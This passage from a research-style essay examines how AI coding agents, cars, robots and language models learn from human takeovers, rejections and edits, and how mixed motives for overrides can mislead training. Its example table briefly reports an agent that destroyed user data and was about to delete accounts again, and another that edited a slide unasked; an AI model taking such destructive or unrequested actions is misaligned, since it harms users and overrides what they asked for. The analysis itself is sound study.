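Nakashima and colleagues suggest filtering out unexplained rejections. One of their rules drops any pull request that its own author closed within a week. In their tests, the rule was moderately good at separating unexplained rejections from explained ones, scoring 69% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Filtering makes the remaining data easier to analyse, but it can't reveal why people closed the pull requests it removes.

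None of the three studies has a category for expected harm. If a maintainer rejected a pull request because it would leak passwords, the researchers would probably classify the rejection under bugs or incorrect fixes, as they would one over a misaligned button.

### Six examples under the four types

The published examples are detailed enough to try sorting them into the four types of override. The table's third column gives the closest type, and the fourth column gives another defensible choice.

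| What happened | Published label | Closest type | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer objects that an agent's changes to a cloud service would delete user accounts again (Tang and colleagues) | Broken instruction, damage hard to reverse | Safety override | Fault correction |
| A user stops an agent that is running installation commands instead of editing a text file (*SWE-chat*) | Interruption | Fault correction | Safety override |
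| An agent asked to split a list into pages builds an endless scroll, and the developer asks how to reach the next page (Tang and colleagues) | Misread intent | Preference override | Fault correction |
| A user asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format, which the user wanted to keep (Tang and colleagues) | Overreach, misread intent | Fault correction | Preference override |
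| A developer keeps a series of written-out tests when CodeRabbit suggests a compact loop (Lin and colleagues) | Developer preference | Preference override | Convenience override |
| A contributor closes a very large pull request to split it into smaller ones (Nakashima and colleagues) | Too large | Convenience override | Fault correction |

In the cloud example, the developer objected twice. The first objection came after the agent had destroyed user data, too late to prevent that harm. The second was clearly a safety override, since it came when an error message indicated that the agent's next changes would delete the accounts again. Tang and colleagues treat the exchange as one episode and label it by its worst damage, so two readers could agree on how to classify each message but disagree on how to classify the episode.

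After stopping the installation commands, the user repeated the original request word for word. The stop was a safety override if the user was worried about what the commands might do to the computer, and a fault correction if the user only wanted the right file edited. The message fits both explanations equally well.

The disagreement over the endless scroll is about what counts as pagination. Some programmers would say that "paginate" means separate pages, which makes the scroll an error. Others would accept it as one way to do the job. A strict reader might not count the exchange as an override, since the developer only asked a question.

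The slide example raises a similar problem. Both formats are acceptable, which suggests that the rejection reflects a preference. But the user had asked for an explanation and the agent edited the document instead, which most people would call a mistake.

In the fifth example, the developer replied that the existing tests were still readable. This suggests a preference, but it could also be an excuse to avoid spending time changing tests that work. Preference is more likely, because CodeRabbit had offered to write the loop, so rejecting the change would have saved little effort.

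Rejecting the large pull request looks like a convenience override because its size would not matter if reviewing took no effort. A contributor might also split it to follow a project's rules, or because mistakes are easier to miss in a large change. If those mistakes could cause harm, the rejection could be a safety override.

Researchers who used the four types as a codebook would therefore probably agree with each other less often than the annotators in *SWE-chat* did, who only had to recognise the content of a message. They would also need a "cannot determine" label for cases such as the interrupted installation.

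## Training cars and robots on human takeovers

Researchers who train cars and robots on takeovers seldom record why the person took over. Instead, they assume a reason and build each algorithm's training signal on that assumption. Four methods published between 2018 and 2023 established this approach, and work from 2025 and 2026 still uses versions of them.

### Copying the human's recovery

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let a human driver take control of a learning car at any moment and keep it until the car was safe again. Only the driver's actions during these takeovers join the original demonstrations in the training data. The policy then learns to imitate them, typically by minimising the average of

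−log π(*a*ₕ | *s*)

where *s* is the situation, *a*ₕ is what the human did, and π(*a*ₕ | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The loss is zero when the policy is certain to do the same and grows as the probability shrinks.

The method assumes that a takeover means the car has entered an unsafe state and the human is steering it back to safety. This assumption is false when the human takes over to follow a prettier road.

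In the experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every policy started from 10,000 human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never hit anything or left the road. The policy trained with ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too short for these differences to be statistically reliable.

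They also used the takeovers to learn a threshold for danger. Their policy is a group of neural networks whose "doubt" rises as they disagree more. The threshold is the average doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, cars that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. This works only if the takeovers were safety overrides. A driver who changes lanes out of preference on a familiar, empty road adds a low doubt value, which lowers the threshold until ordinary driving counts as dangerous.

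### Treating silence as approval

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the stretches where the human left the car alone. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use those as well. Their policy gives every action a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) and picks the cheapest. Training adjusts the costs around a threshold *B* with three losses:

- For actions that no takeover followed, the loss is max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*), which pushes the cost below the threshold.
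- For actions just before a takeover, it is max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)), which pushes the cost above the threshold.
- For the human's own actions, it is the sum of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) over every alternative *a*′, which makes the human's choice the cheapest.

The total loss is the first two losses plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set *B* to 0 and λ to 1, and counted the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad.

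The assumption is that the human has a fixed standard for "good enough" and takes over as soon as the car falls below it, and not before. It is doubtful that the standard is fixed or that people reliably take over when the car fails to meet it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a lack of intervention can mean that the person wasn't paying attention. A driver's standard also changes with circumstances, such as being late for work.

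On a one-tenth-scale car, the method learned to take a right turn without collisions after 311 samples of human control. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its final policy was jerkier, scoring 0.0217 against the method's 0.0135 and the human's 0.0114. Spencer and colleagues attribute the jerkiness to HG-DAgger having learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. A policy trained on demonstrations alone still hadn't mastered the turn after 1,680 samples.

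In another of their experiments, which used a simulated racing game, the artificial expert gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it let some bad actions pass and interrupted some good ones. Both this method and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Mixed motives might have a similar effect, because a human's overrides would look just as inconsistent if the reasons for them varied and the policy had no information about those reasons.

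Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the absence of interventions, but with an explicit model of how interventions come about.

### Changing the weights

A robot's log contains long stretches of routine work and only a few takeovers. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that imitates the whole log but gives some entries more weight. It minimises the average of

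−*w* log π(*a* | *s*), where *w* = *P*\*(*c*)/*P*(*c*)

Here *c* is the class of the entry, *P*(*c*) is that class's share of the log, and *P*\*(*c*) is the share the designers want it to have. They give human interventions a share of one half and the 15 robot actions before each intervention a share of zero. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. Demonstrations keep their share, and the robot's other actions get the rest.

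| Class | Share of the log (invented) | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot actions just before an intervention | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

Sirius therefore assumes that the robot was about to fail when the human stepped in, and that the human handled the situation well. Its forerunner, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), makes the narrower assumption that people step in when a robot struggles with a difficult part of the task and hand back control afterwards.

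In tests such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods, Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods. It performed best when the interventions' share was one half, and removing the special treatment of any class made it perform worse.

The weights would also magnify a wrong assumption about why an operator stepped in. In the table above, an operator who steps in out of impatience creates entries that count ten times as much as those from the robot's ordinary work. Sirius can also save memory by deleting the recordings with the fewest interventions first. In the experiments, this worked as well as or better than keeping everything, but with an impatient operator it would keep the recordings that most reflect that impatience.

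### Penalising the takeover

The methods so far copy what the human did, so they work less well when the human responds poorly. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that people are better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard instead of learning to avoid the situation.

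RLIF uses the timing of the takeover instead. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Later rewards count slightly less, so reinforcement learning teaches the policy to avoid takeovers or at least delay them.

The human does not have to act well under this method, but takeovers must be more likely when the robot's action is bad. Luo and colleagues built this into most of their simulated experts. Such an expert uses a separate estimate of how well the task will go to compare its own next action with the robot's. If its own is better by more than a set margin, it takes over with a probability of, for example, 95%, and otherwise 5%. They also tested experts that took over at random. The scores below are averages over experts of varying skill, on a scale where 100 is the score of the best reference expert.

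| Simulated task | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping robot | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with poor experts. With an expert that scored about 15 on the hopping task, RLIF scored 108 and HG-DAgger scored 25. The middle column shows that RLIF's score depends on when people take over, at least for the first two tasks. On the hopping task, RLIF still scored 91 with random takeovers, so a good final score is weak evidence that the takeovers were informative.

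A human operator then supervised a real robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in six rounds (about 20 minutes) and to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. These tasks leave little room for personal preference, since inserting the peg either succeeds or fails.

Luo and colleagues also prove that RLIF's worst-case shortfall is no larger than DAgger's. The proof assumes that the expert's own behaviour would not prompt extra takeovers. A driver who takes the wheel after remembering an errand violates this assumption, because no way of driving would have prevented the takeover. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* makes a similar assumption, modelling the takeover as an emergency stop for when "something bad happens".

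### Ten takeovers at a junction

Suppose an automated car's log contains ten takeovers at one junction.

| Reason | Takeovers | Type | What the car was doing | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collision | 2 | Safety override | Pulling out | Braked |
| Late lane change | 3 | Fault correction | Staying in the wrong lane on the approach | Changed lanes |
| Slowness | 5 | Convenience override | Waiting at the line | Pulled out |

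Suppose also that the car reached the line 100 times and that its policy could not distinguish between the gaps in traffic. The car waited 50 times and pulled out 50 times. The lane-change takeovers happened before the car reached the line, so they do not affect this choice.

Leaving aside anything that happens later, RLIF's reward averages −5/50 = −0.10 for waiting and −2/50 = −0.04 for pulling out, so the car learns to pull out. If it always did so, 100 such gaps would produce four near collisions instead of two. Takeovers at the line would still fall from seven to four, because the car would no longer wait.

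Waiting wrongly scores worse because the penalty is the same for a near collision as for a few lost seconds. If each near collision were penalized more than 2.5 times as heavily as each takeover for slowness, waiting would score better. If the log contained only the safety overrides, waiting would receive a penalty of 0 and the car would learn to wait.

The fall in takeovers matters because researchers often use it to measure progress. *ARMADA* (2025), for example, reports that its robots' intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA's robots started from a higher rate. If people intervene for different reasons, a falling rate can hide a growing danger, as it does at the junction.

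Imitation leads to a similar result in a different way. All five human actions at the line are examples of pulling out. The two examples of braking come from a car already in the junction, so the policy learns from them to brake there, not to wait at the line. The original demonstrations weaken the effect. If they included 20 such gaps and the driver waited at half of them, the five takeovers would raise the policy's chance of pulling out from 10/20 (50%) to 15/25 (60%).

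Sirius would go further by dropping the waits and departures that came just before takeovers, leaving 45 waits and 48 departures by the car. If the human's five departures received half the weight at this gap and there were no demonstrations, the policy would pull out with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 48/93, or 76%. Expert Intervention Learning has some evidence for waiting, since it counts 45 of the 50 waits as good enough, but it also counts 48 of the 50 departures as good enough.

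Imitation works better for the lane changes because it gives the car examples of where to move over. With the penalty, the car has to learn this by trial and error.

These results depend on impatient drivers pulling out into gaps that look, to the policy, like the ones where the car nearly crashed. If the policy can tell long gaps from short ones, and drivers lost patience only at the long ones, both methods can instead teach the car to stop hesitating when the road is clear, which would be an improvement.

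### Preference pairs from takeovers

Takeovers can also supply preference pairs that favour the human's action. In Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, the driving policy first imitates the actions taken during takeovers and then trains on such pairs. For a situation *x*, the policy's action *y* and the expert's action *y*′, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log π(*y*′ | *x*) − β log π(*y* | *x*) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

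where σ is the sigmoid function and β and γ are both 0.1. The last term is a constant that makes the loss zero once the expert's action is the policy's first choice. If the policy considers its own action ten times as likely as the expert's, the loss is about 0.13.

The "expert" is a program that plans by fixed rules and has perfect information about the simulated traffic. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. After four rounds of training, the policy's driving score had risen from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of 220 test routes it finished on time and without violations had risen from 25% to 41%. In a single round, imitation and pairs together worked better than either alone.

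The trained car still tended to stay put after stopping, especially at junctions with traffic lights. TakeAD attributes this to the original model, which detects traffic lights but not whether they are red or green. The choice of takeovers may also contribute, because a car that sits still for too long will often trigger neither of the expert's rules, so the log would contain few corrections for excessive waiting. The lack of convenience overrides may therefore leave this car too timid, although the five in the earlier junction example made the car too bold.

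The team's remedy is a fixed rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has been still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any training on takeovers, this rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 29% to 14%, but it also lowered the score for avoiding infractions from 0.77 to 0.67.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several pairs from each moment of human control. Their display shows where the car is heading over the next second, so that the person can take over before anything goes wrong. The method assumes that the human's action would also beat the car's in the next few predicted situations. In the driving test it used four of these, covering 0.4 seconds, so each step of human control produced five pairs. The training loss adds an imitation term to

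−log σ(β log π(*a*ₕ | *s*) − β log π(*a* | *s*))

where *a* is the car's action.

With human supervision, the simulated car reached its destination in 76% of tests after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best earlier method, 1% for Expert Intervention Learning and 95% for the human expert. With an artificial supervisor, looking more than about four steps ahead made the car drive worse, because the supervisor's action no longer suited the predicted situation. An impatient driver's action may become unsuitable especially soon, since a gap that is safe to enter now can close within a second.

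### Corrections while robots work

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains robots on a mixture of demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and human corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP, which works in three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
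2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, using a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for a successful finish and a large negative number for a failure.
3. The robot's policy trains on all the data, with each action marked "positive" or "negative" according to whether it improved that prediction enough. At work, the robot receives the "positive" mark and so favours the better actions.

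The policy's loss for each action is −log π(*a* | *s*) − α log π(*a* | *I*, *s*), where *I* is the mark and α sets the balance between learning with and without it.

Amin and colleagues always mark human corrections as "positive", whatever the second model predicts, because they assume that experts always give good corrections. They concede that people correct inconsistently and can do little to improve the robot's overall speed. RECAP pushes the robot to work faster mainly by penalizing each step.

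This partly solves the junction problem. The designers choose how heavily to penalize delay relative to failure, so the penalty does not depend on how patient the supervisors are. But the five impatient departures would still enter the data as "positive" actions, even if the second model predicted that they would lead to a crash.

RECAP more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. The espresso robot worked for 13 hours without a break. These gains come from both the robots' own attempts and the corrections, so they do not measure the value of the corrections alone.

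### The reasons people had in these experiments

In most of the experiments, people or programs had only one reason to intervene, which was that the car or robot was doing badly. Sirius had one operator for each task, and its creators acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. The operator in the model-car experiment had two criteria, collisions and jerky driving, but both were labelled "bad" in the training data. This did no obvious harm, because the researchers wanted the car to avoid both.

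Cai and colleagues came closest to testing mixed motives with real people. They told five students to take over when the predicted path looked "unsafe, illegal, or inconsistent with their desired actions", and to put safety first and then steer the car towards their personal preferences. The data therefore probably contain safety overrides, fault corrections and preference overrides, but each stored pair has only the situation and the two actions. The study's artificial expert took over for predicted crashes and for driving too slowly, and those takeovers also went into one dataset.

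The method worked well despite the mixture, which is some evidence that pooling need not ruin training. But the students' shared priority was to reach the destination safely, and the tests also mainly measured success and progress along the route. Cai and colleagues cite smoother steering as a sign that the car matched human preferences better. They do not report whether it learned individual students' preferences, or how often the students took over for each reason.

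*GAINS* (2026) addresses inconsistent intervention signals. In its simulated tasks, trained expert programs carry out the recovery. But inconsistency is a different problem from mixed motives. A driver who takes over every time the car hesitates is consistent, and an RLIF car would learn even faster from that driver to stop waiting.

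## Training language models on edits to their text

Comparing a draft with the user's edited version shows exactly which words changed, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that the user disliked something. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a low rating for factual accuracy may not show where the mistake is, because a response can be thousands of words long.

Edits also allow closer comparisons than ordinary RLHF, where the two responses that annotators compare may differ in many ways and may both be bad. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue that pairing an edited text with its original is more informative, because the two differ only where a person chose to change something.

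People also change text that has nothing wrong with it. For *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), annotators corrected some machine translations and only marked the wrong words in others. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked. When marking, they left 26.20% of sentences untouched, compared with only 0.29% when correcting. Part of the gap arises because marking allows fewer kinds of correction, but the researchers also saw a general tendency to over-edit.

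### Three signals from one edit

Misra and colleagues work out when each of three training signals should succeed: imitating the edited text, preferring it to the original, and treating the edit distance as a penalty. Below, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to text *y* given *x*, π₀ is the model that wrote the original drafts, and β is a constant.

- Imitation maximises the average of log π(*y*′ | *x*).
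- Preference training maximises the average of log σ(β log[π(*y*′ | *x*)/π₀(*y*′ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)]).
- Cost training fits a function *f*(*x*, *y*) that predicts how heavily a user would edit *y*, by minimising its average squared error. It then minimises the average of *f*(*x*, *y*) + β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] over texts that the new model writes.

Preference training raises the probability of the edited text and lowers that of the original, both relative to π₀. In cost training, the β term keeps the new model close to π₀. For their proofs, Misra and colleagues also make *f* pessimistic by setting it to the highest cost predicted by any function that fits the log about equally well.

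The analysis of preference training and imitation assumes that users edit towards a single ideal model, π\*. If *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user turns *y* into *y*′, then

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*)/*q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*)/π\*(*y* | *x*)

Users must turn *y* into *y*′ more often than *y*′ into *y*, in proportion to how much better *y*′ is. They must also have at least a probability γ of producing the best possible text in a single edit. One round of editing then leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the model's texts and the ideal, or at most a fifth if γ is 0.8.

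This assumption leaves out people's reasons for editing. If users often delete sound paragraphs to avoid checking them, and seldom add such paragraphs, the equation implies that the shorter text is better.

Under these assumptions, imitation works best when users fully correct the drafts, or when the drafts were already nearly ideal. If users stop halfway, the model learns to write half-corrected text, and more data does not help. Preference training depends on the direction of each edit rather than its size, but the log has to cover the kinds of text the new model might write. Cost training is the best choice when the cost follows a simple rule and the original model already produces good texts often enough. Misra and colleagues did not test cost training because it was hard to implement.

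They tested the others on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. Each kind of document had a hidden list of style preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A "strong" user applied the whole list in every edit, and a "weak" user applied only part of it. After training on edits from one of these users, the models wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

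| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, preference training beat imitation when the edits came from weak users. With strong users, preference training did better than imitation on emails but worse on summaries, where it was also worse than no training. Models trained with preference training tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut off the repeated text before scoring.

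The last two rows combine the signals. Joint training maximises the preference objective plus λ times the imitation objective. Switching trains the imitation, preference and joint models separately, then chooses among them for each new request. It picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log *t*/*N*)

where *t* is the number of requests and *N* is how often that model has written the text. The second term gives rarely used models another chance.

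Misra and colleagues favour switching because it never fell far behind the best method. Its largest shortfall in any column was 0.159, practically the same as joint training's 0.161 and much smaller than that of imitation alone (0.58) or preference training alone (0.87). But the simulated users edited only for style, so the results do not show how any of these methods would perform on a log that also contains corrections of dangerous errors.

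### A wrong dose and a stiff tone

Real edit logs contain both safety corrections and stylistic changes. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians editing AI-drafted notes corrected drug doses, but also condensed paragraphs and turned them into lists.

| Original | Edited | Word-level distance |
|---|---|---|
| Take 8 mg each night. | Take 3 mg each night. | 1 |
| Patients must not discontinue treatment without medical authorisation. | Please check with your doctor before you stop. | 8 |
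| Non-compliance may result in recurrence of symptoms. | Otherwise, your illness could soon come back. | 7 |

Changing the dose takes one word replacement. The two sentences rewritten for tone share no words with the originals and have the same lengths, so they take 8 and 7 replacements. Tone therefore accounts for 15 of the 16 replacements, or 94%.

A model that learned the friendlier tone but kept the wrong dose would therefore avoid 94% of the editing, while one that corrected the dose but kept the stiff tone would avoid only 6%. The lesson about tone is also easier to reuse, because the next leaflet may be about a drug with a different correct dose.

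The label in a preference pair doesn't depend on the edit distance. The pair keeps both leaflets in full, so a reviewer can still find the changed digit, but it doesn't record the editor's reasons or the relative importance of the changes. The label would still be "edited version is better" if the editor had changed only the dose or only the tone.

From this pair, preference training would still teach the model mostly about tone. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so each replaced word adds a term inside σ. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has shifted the log-probabilities by 2 in favour of each of the 15 friendlier words, but has not affected the dose. Ignoring the words the leaflets share, the value inside σ is 0.1 × 15 × 2 = 3, and the loss, −log σ(3), has fallen from 0.69 to 0.049. If the model also learned the dose equally well, the loss would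 fall only to 0.040.

Imitation at least shows the model the right dose, but only as one word among 20. A wrong dose could injure someone, yet none of the three signals gives the dose extra weight for that reason.

### Describing the user's taste in words

Instead of retraining the model, a developer can try to work out what the user wants and add it to the model's instructions. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call this approach PRELUDE. Their algorithm for it, CIPHER, handles each new request as follows:

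1. It finds the *k* most similar earlier requests and retrieves the preference it inferred for each.
2. If *k* is more than 1, a language model merges these into one description.
3. The language model writes a text that follows the description.
4. The user edits the text, and the edit distance is the cost.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the language model writes a new description that best explains the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.
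6. CIPHER stores the description with a numerical summary of the request.

Without the threshold, if the user changed almost nothing because the description was right, a language model given only that tiny edit would wrongly infer that the user had no preference.

Gao and colleagues created the summary and email tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted. They used GPT-4 to simulate the user and gave it the hidden preference for each kind of document. GPT-4 first checked whether a text satisfied the preference, and edited only the texts that did not. They added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every text, including those that already satisfied the preference.

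Across 200 summaries, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by just under a third, from 48,269 to 32,974 tokens (words or word fragments). For emails, it cut the total by 73%, from 31,103 to 8,391. The totals were far lower for a model given the hidden preferences, at 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails.

Fewer edits do not prove that CIPHER found the right preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was more similar to the true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. The version with the fewest email edits passed this test only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The preferences for different kinds of email overlap, so a description that fits the wrong kind can still improve the text.

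Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit CIPHER's summaries. The editors left 60% unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the model that was given the preferences. But the editors were applying preferences the researchers had assigned them, so the test does not show whether CIPHER can learn someone's own taste.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that users edit for correctness as well as taste, but PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit. Given the leaflet, CIPHER would probably infer "plain, friendly language", which explains 15 of the 16 changed words, and miss the change to the dose. It could also infer "prefers lower doses", which would be dangerous in the next leaflet. Users can read and correct these descriptions, which is an advantage over retraining only if they take the time to look.

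### How researchers label edits

Labels could help developers treat an edit to the dose differently from an edit to the tone. Several projects have labelled edits or collected them alongside other judgments. For Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose the better of two responses and sometimes edited it to improve it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 14,461 edited responses. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 18 professional writers make 8,035 edits to AI-written fiction and essays.

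Researchers in machine translation have long distinguished necessary edits from preferential ones. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) examined how five students corrected a translation into Finnish. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional corrections to translations into Sinhala and other languages.

| Data | What the labels record | Label for harm | Agreement |
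|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Which response is better, and by how much | None for the edits | Not given with the description of the data |
| Wang and colleagues | Written feedback on helpfulness and a summary of the edit | None; filters remove unsafe requests | Keeps the three annotators who agree most |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Seven faults of style | None | Overlap of 0.57 in the passages that three writers chose |
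| Koponen and Salmi | Whether each edit is correct and necessary | None | The two researchers settled doubtful cases by discussion |
| Wijesiri and colleagues | Type of translation error, or style | None | Kappa of 0.70 among three people |

Meta's annotators rated their chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the rejected one. If they then edited the chosen response, the data ranks the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last. The ranking doesn't record why they made the edit. Meta also discards pairs with similar responses. If "similar" refers to the wording rather than the quality, this rule could remove an edit that changed only the dose in a leaflet.

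NVIDIA's data comes closest to recording reasons for edits. One group of annotators explained in 2 to 10 sentences how helpful a response was, and another group edited the response to address those comments. Some editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues call these "bad edits" and use the resulting responses as the worse ones in preference pairs. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors deleted text partly because deleting is easier than writing, so some bad edits were probably convenience overrides.

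NVIDIA's rule for selecting annotators who agree could also hide a safety problem. Three to five people commented on each response, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three whose overall ratings were closest to each other, because they found that outliers were usually mistaken. If only one annotator noticed a wrong dose and gave a low rating because of it, the rule could discard that annotator's comment.

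Even professional writers often disagree about style. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs for Chakrabarty and colleagues, and averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. Two of them marked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one as a cliché and the other as unnecessary exposition, and both labels are reasonable.

### Necessary edits and preferential edits

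Koponen and Salmi call an edit necessary if the machine translation would otherwise be incomprehensible, ungrammatical or inaccurate. The students had instructions to use as much of the machine's text as possible, but 235 of their 620 correct edits (38%) were unnecessary. Another 36 unnecessary edits introduced errors, so training a model on them as improvements would teach it to make the text worse.

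The kind of change partly indicates whether it was needed. In this data, 84% of insertions were necessary, but 80% of word order changes were not. The word order figure may not apply to other languages, because Finnish word order is relatively free. *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) later applied the same scheme to edits by 33 students. It also cites an earlier study in which 16% to 25% of edits were preferential.

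The label "necessary" covers both fault corrections and safety overrides, so an edit that fixes a grammatical slip would get the same label as one that fixes a dangerous dose. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, add a score for severity. An error gets 0 points if the text could be better but is not really wrong, 1 if it is minor, 5 if it is major, and 25 if it makes the content completely false or unusable.

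On this scale, a reviewer might give each of the leaflet's stiff sentences 0 points and the wrong dose 5 or 25. The dose would then count for more than the tone, whereas edit distance gives the opposite result. But the scale measures damage to the text rather than harm to the reader. The highest score is for text that needs a total rewrite, and correcting the dose takes only one new digit.

Asking editors for their reasons can reveal more than either scheme. In the interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited mainly for accuracy, for the precision their specialty requires, to meet legal and billing standards, and to make notes more professional and quicker to review. One specialist complained that the AI's notes could make a suitable drug look like "an inappropriate treatment". Correcting such a note protects the doctor's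 reputation as well as the accuracy of the record, so an edit made for accuracy is not always meant to prevent harm to the patient.

Mixing necessary and preferential edits may also make it harder for a model to learn from either. Wijesiri and colleagues trained language models to correct machine translations by imitating professionals. In the literary texts, a classifier built on GPT-5.2 judged 49.5% of the professionals' edits to be purely stylistic. Training made these translations slightly worse. For one small model, the distance from the human version rose from 24.98 to 25.85 edits per 100 words. In a sample of 200 sentences that all needed editing, the model left 71.5% unchanged and matched the human version in 4%. On news and encyclopedia articles, where the professionals' edits were more consistent, the models' edits improved the translations on average.

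Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent edits caused the failure, but their comparison cannot prove it because the datasets also differed in size. The literary data had 5,728 training examples and the news data had 13,305. Filtering the data to make the edits more consistent did not solve the problem.

The copying may also have a simpler cause. Wang and colleagues trained a model by imitation to edit responses, and the model left about 30% of responses unchanged even when the feedback named clear faults. They suggest that copying achieves a low training loss because human editors keep most of the original words. They then added reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on pairs that included unedited responses as the worse option, and the copying stopped.

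## Training code assistants on accepted and rejected suggestions

An edit to a draft shows which words the user changed, but when a programmer turns down a code suggestion, the log may show only that they did not press the Tab key. Companies train on these events anyway, partly because there are so many of them. Cursor's suggestion model, also called Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues.

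### What counts as a rejection

A code suggestion usually appears as grey text at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it. Systems differ in what they record when the programmer does neither. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that, as of August 2022, GitHub Copilot logged a rejection whenever the programmer pressed Escape or typed something that differed from the suggestion. RLinf's plugin adds a timeout of ten seconds.

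The programming interface for Microsoft's editor VS Code now classifies suggestions as accepted, rejected or ignored. The first two require an explicit action by the user. For an ignored suggestion, the editor also reports whether the user typed something different from it, and can identify a newer suggestion that replaced it.

These events carry very different amounts of information about the code.

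| What happens | What it suggests about the code |
|---|---|
| The programmer presses Escape or hides the suggestion | They probably noticed it and wanted it gone, because of the code or because it was in the way |
| The programmer types something different | They wanted other code, or they were already typing and never read the suggestion |
| The programmer clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor | They may be annoyed, or may just have work to do on another line |
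| A newer suggestion replaces it | Nothing |
| Ten seconds pass | Very little, since they may be reading, thinking or away |

De Moor and colleagues count clicks and cursor movements as explicit cancellations, along with Escape.

Even an explicit dismissal may have little to do with the code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's developers, describes an experiment that kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the programmer had ignored it. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, so many of the earlier dismissals were apparently a reaction to seeing the same suggestion twice.

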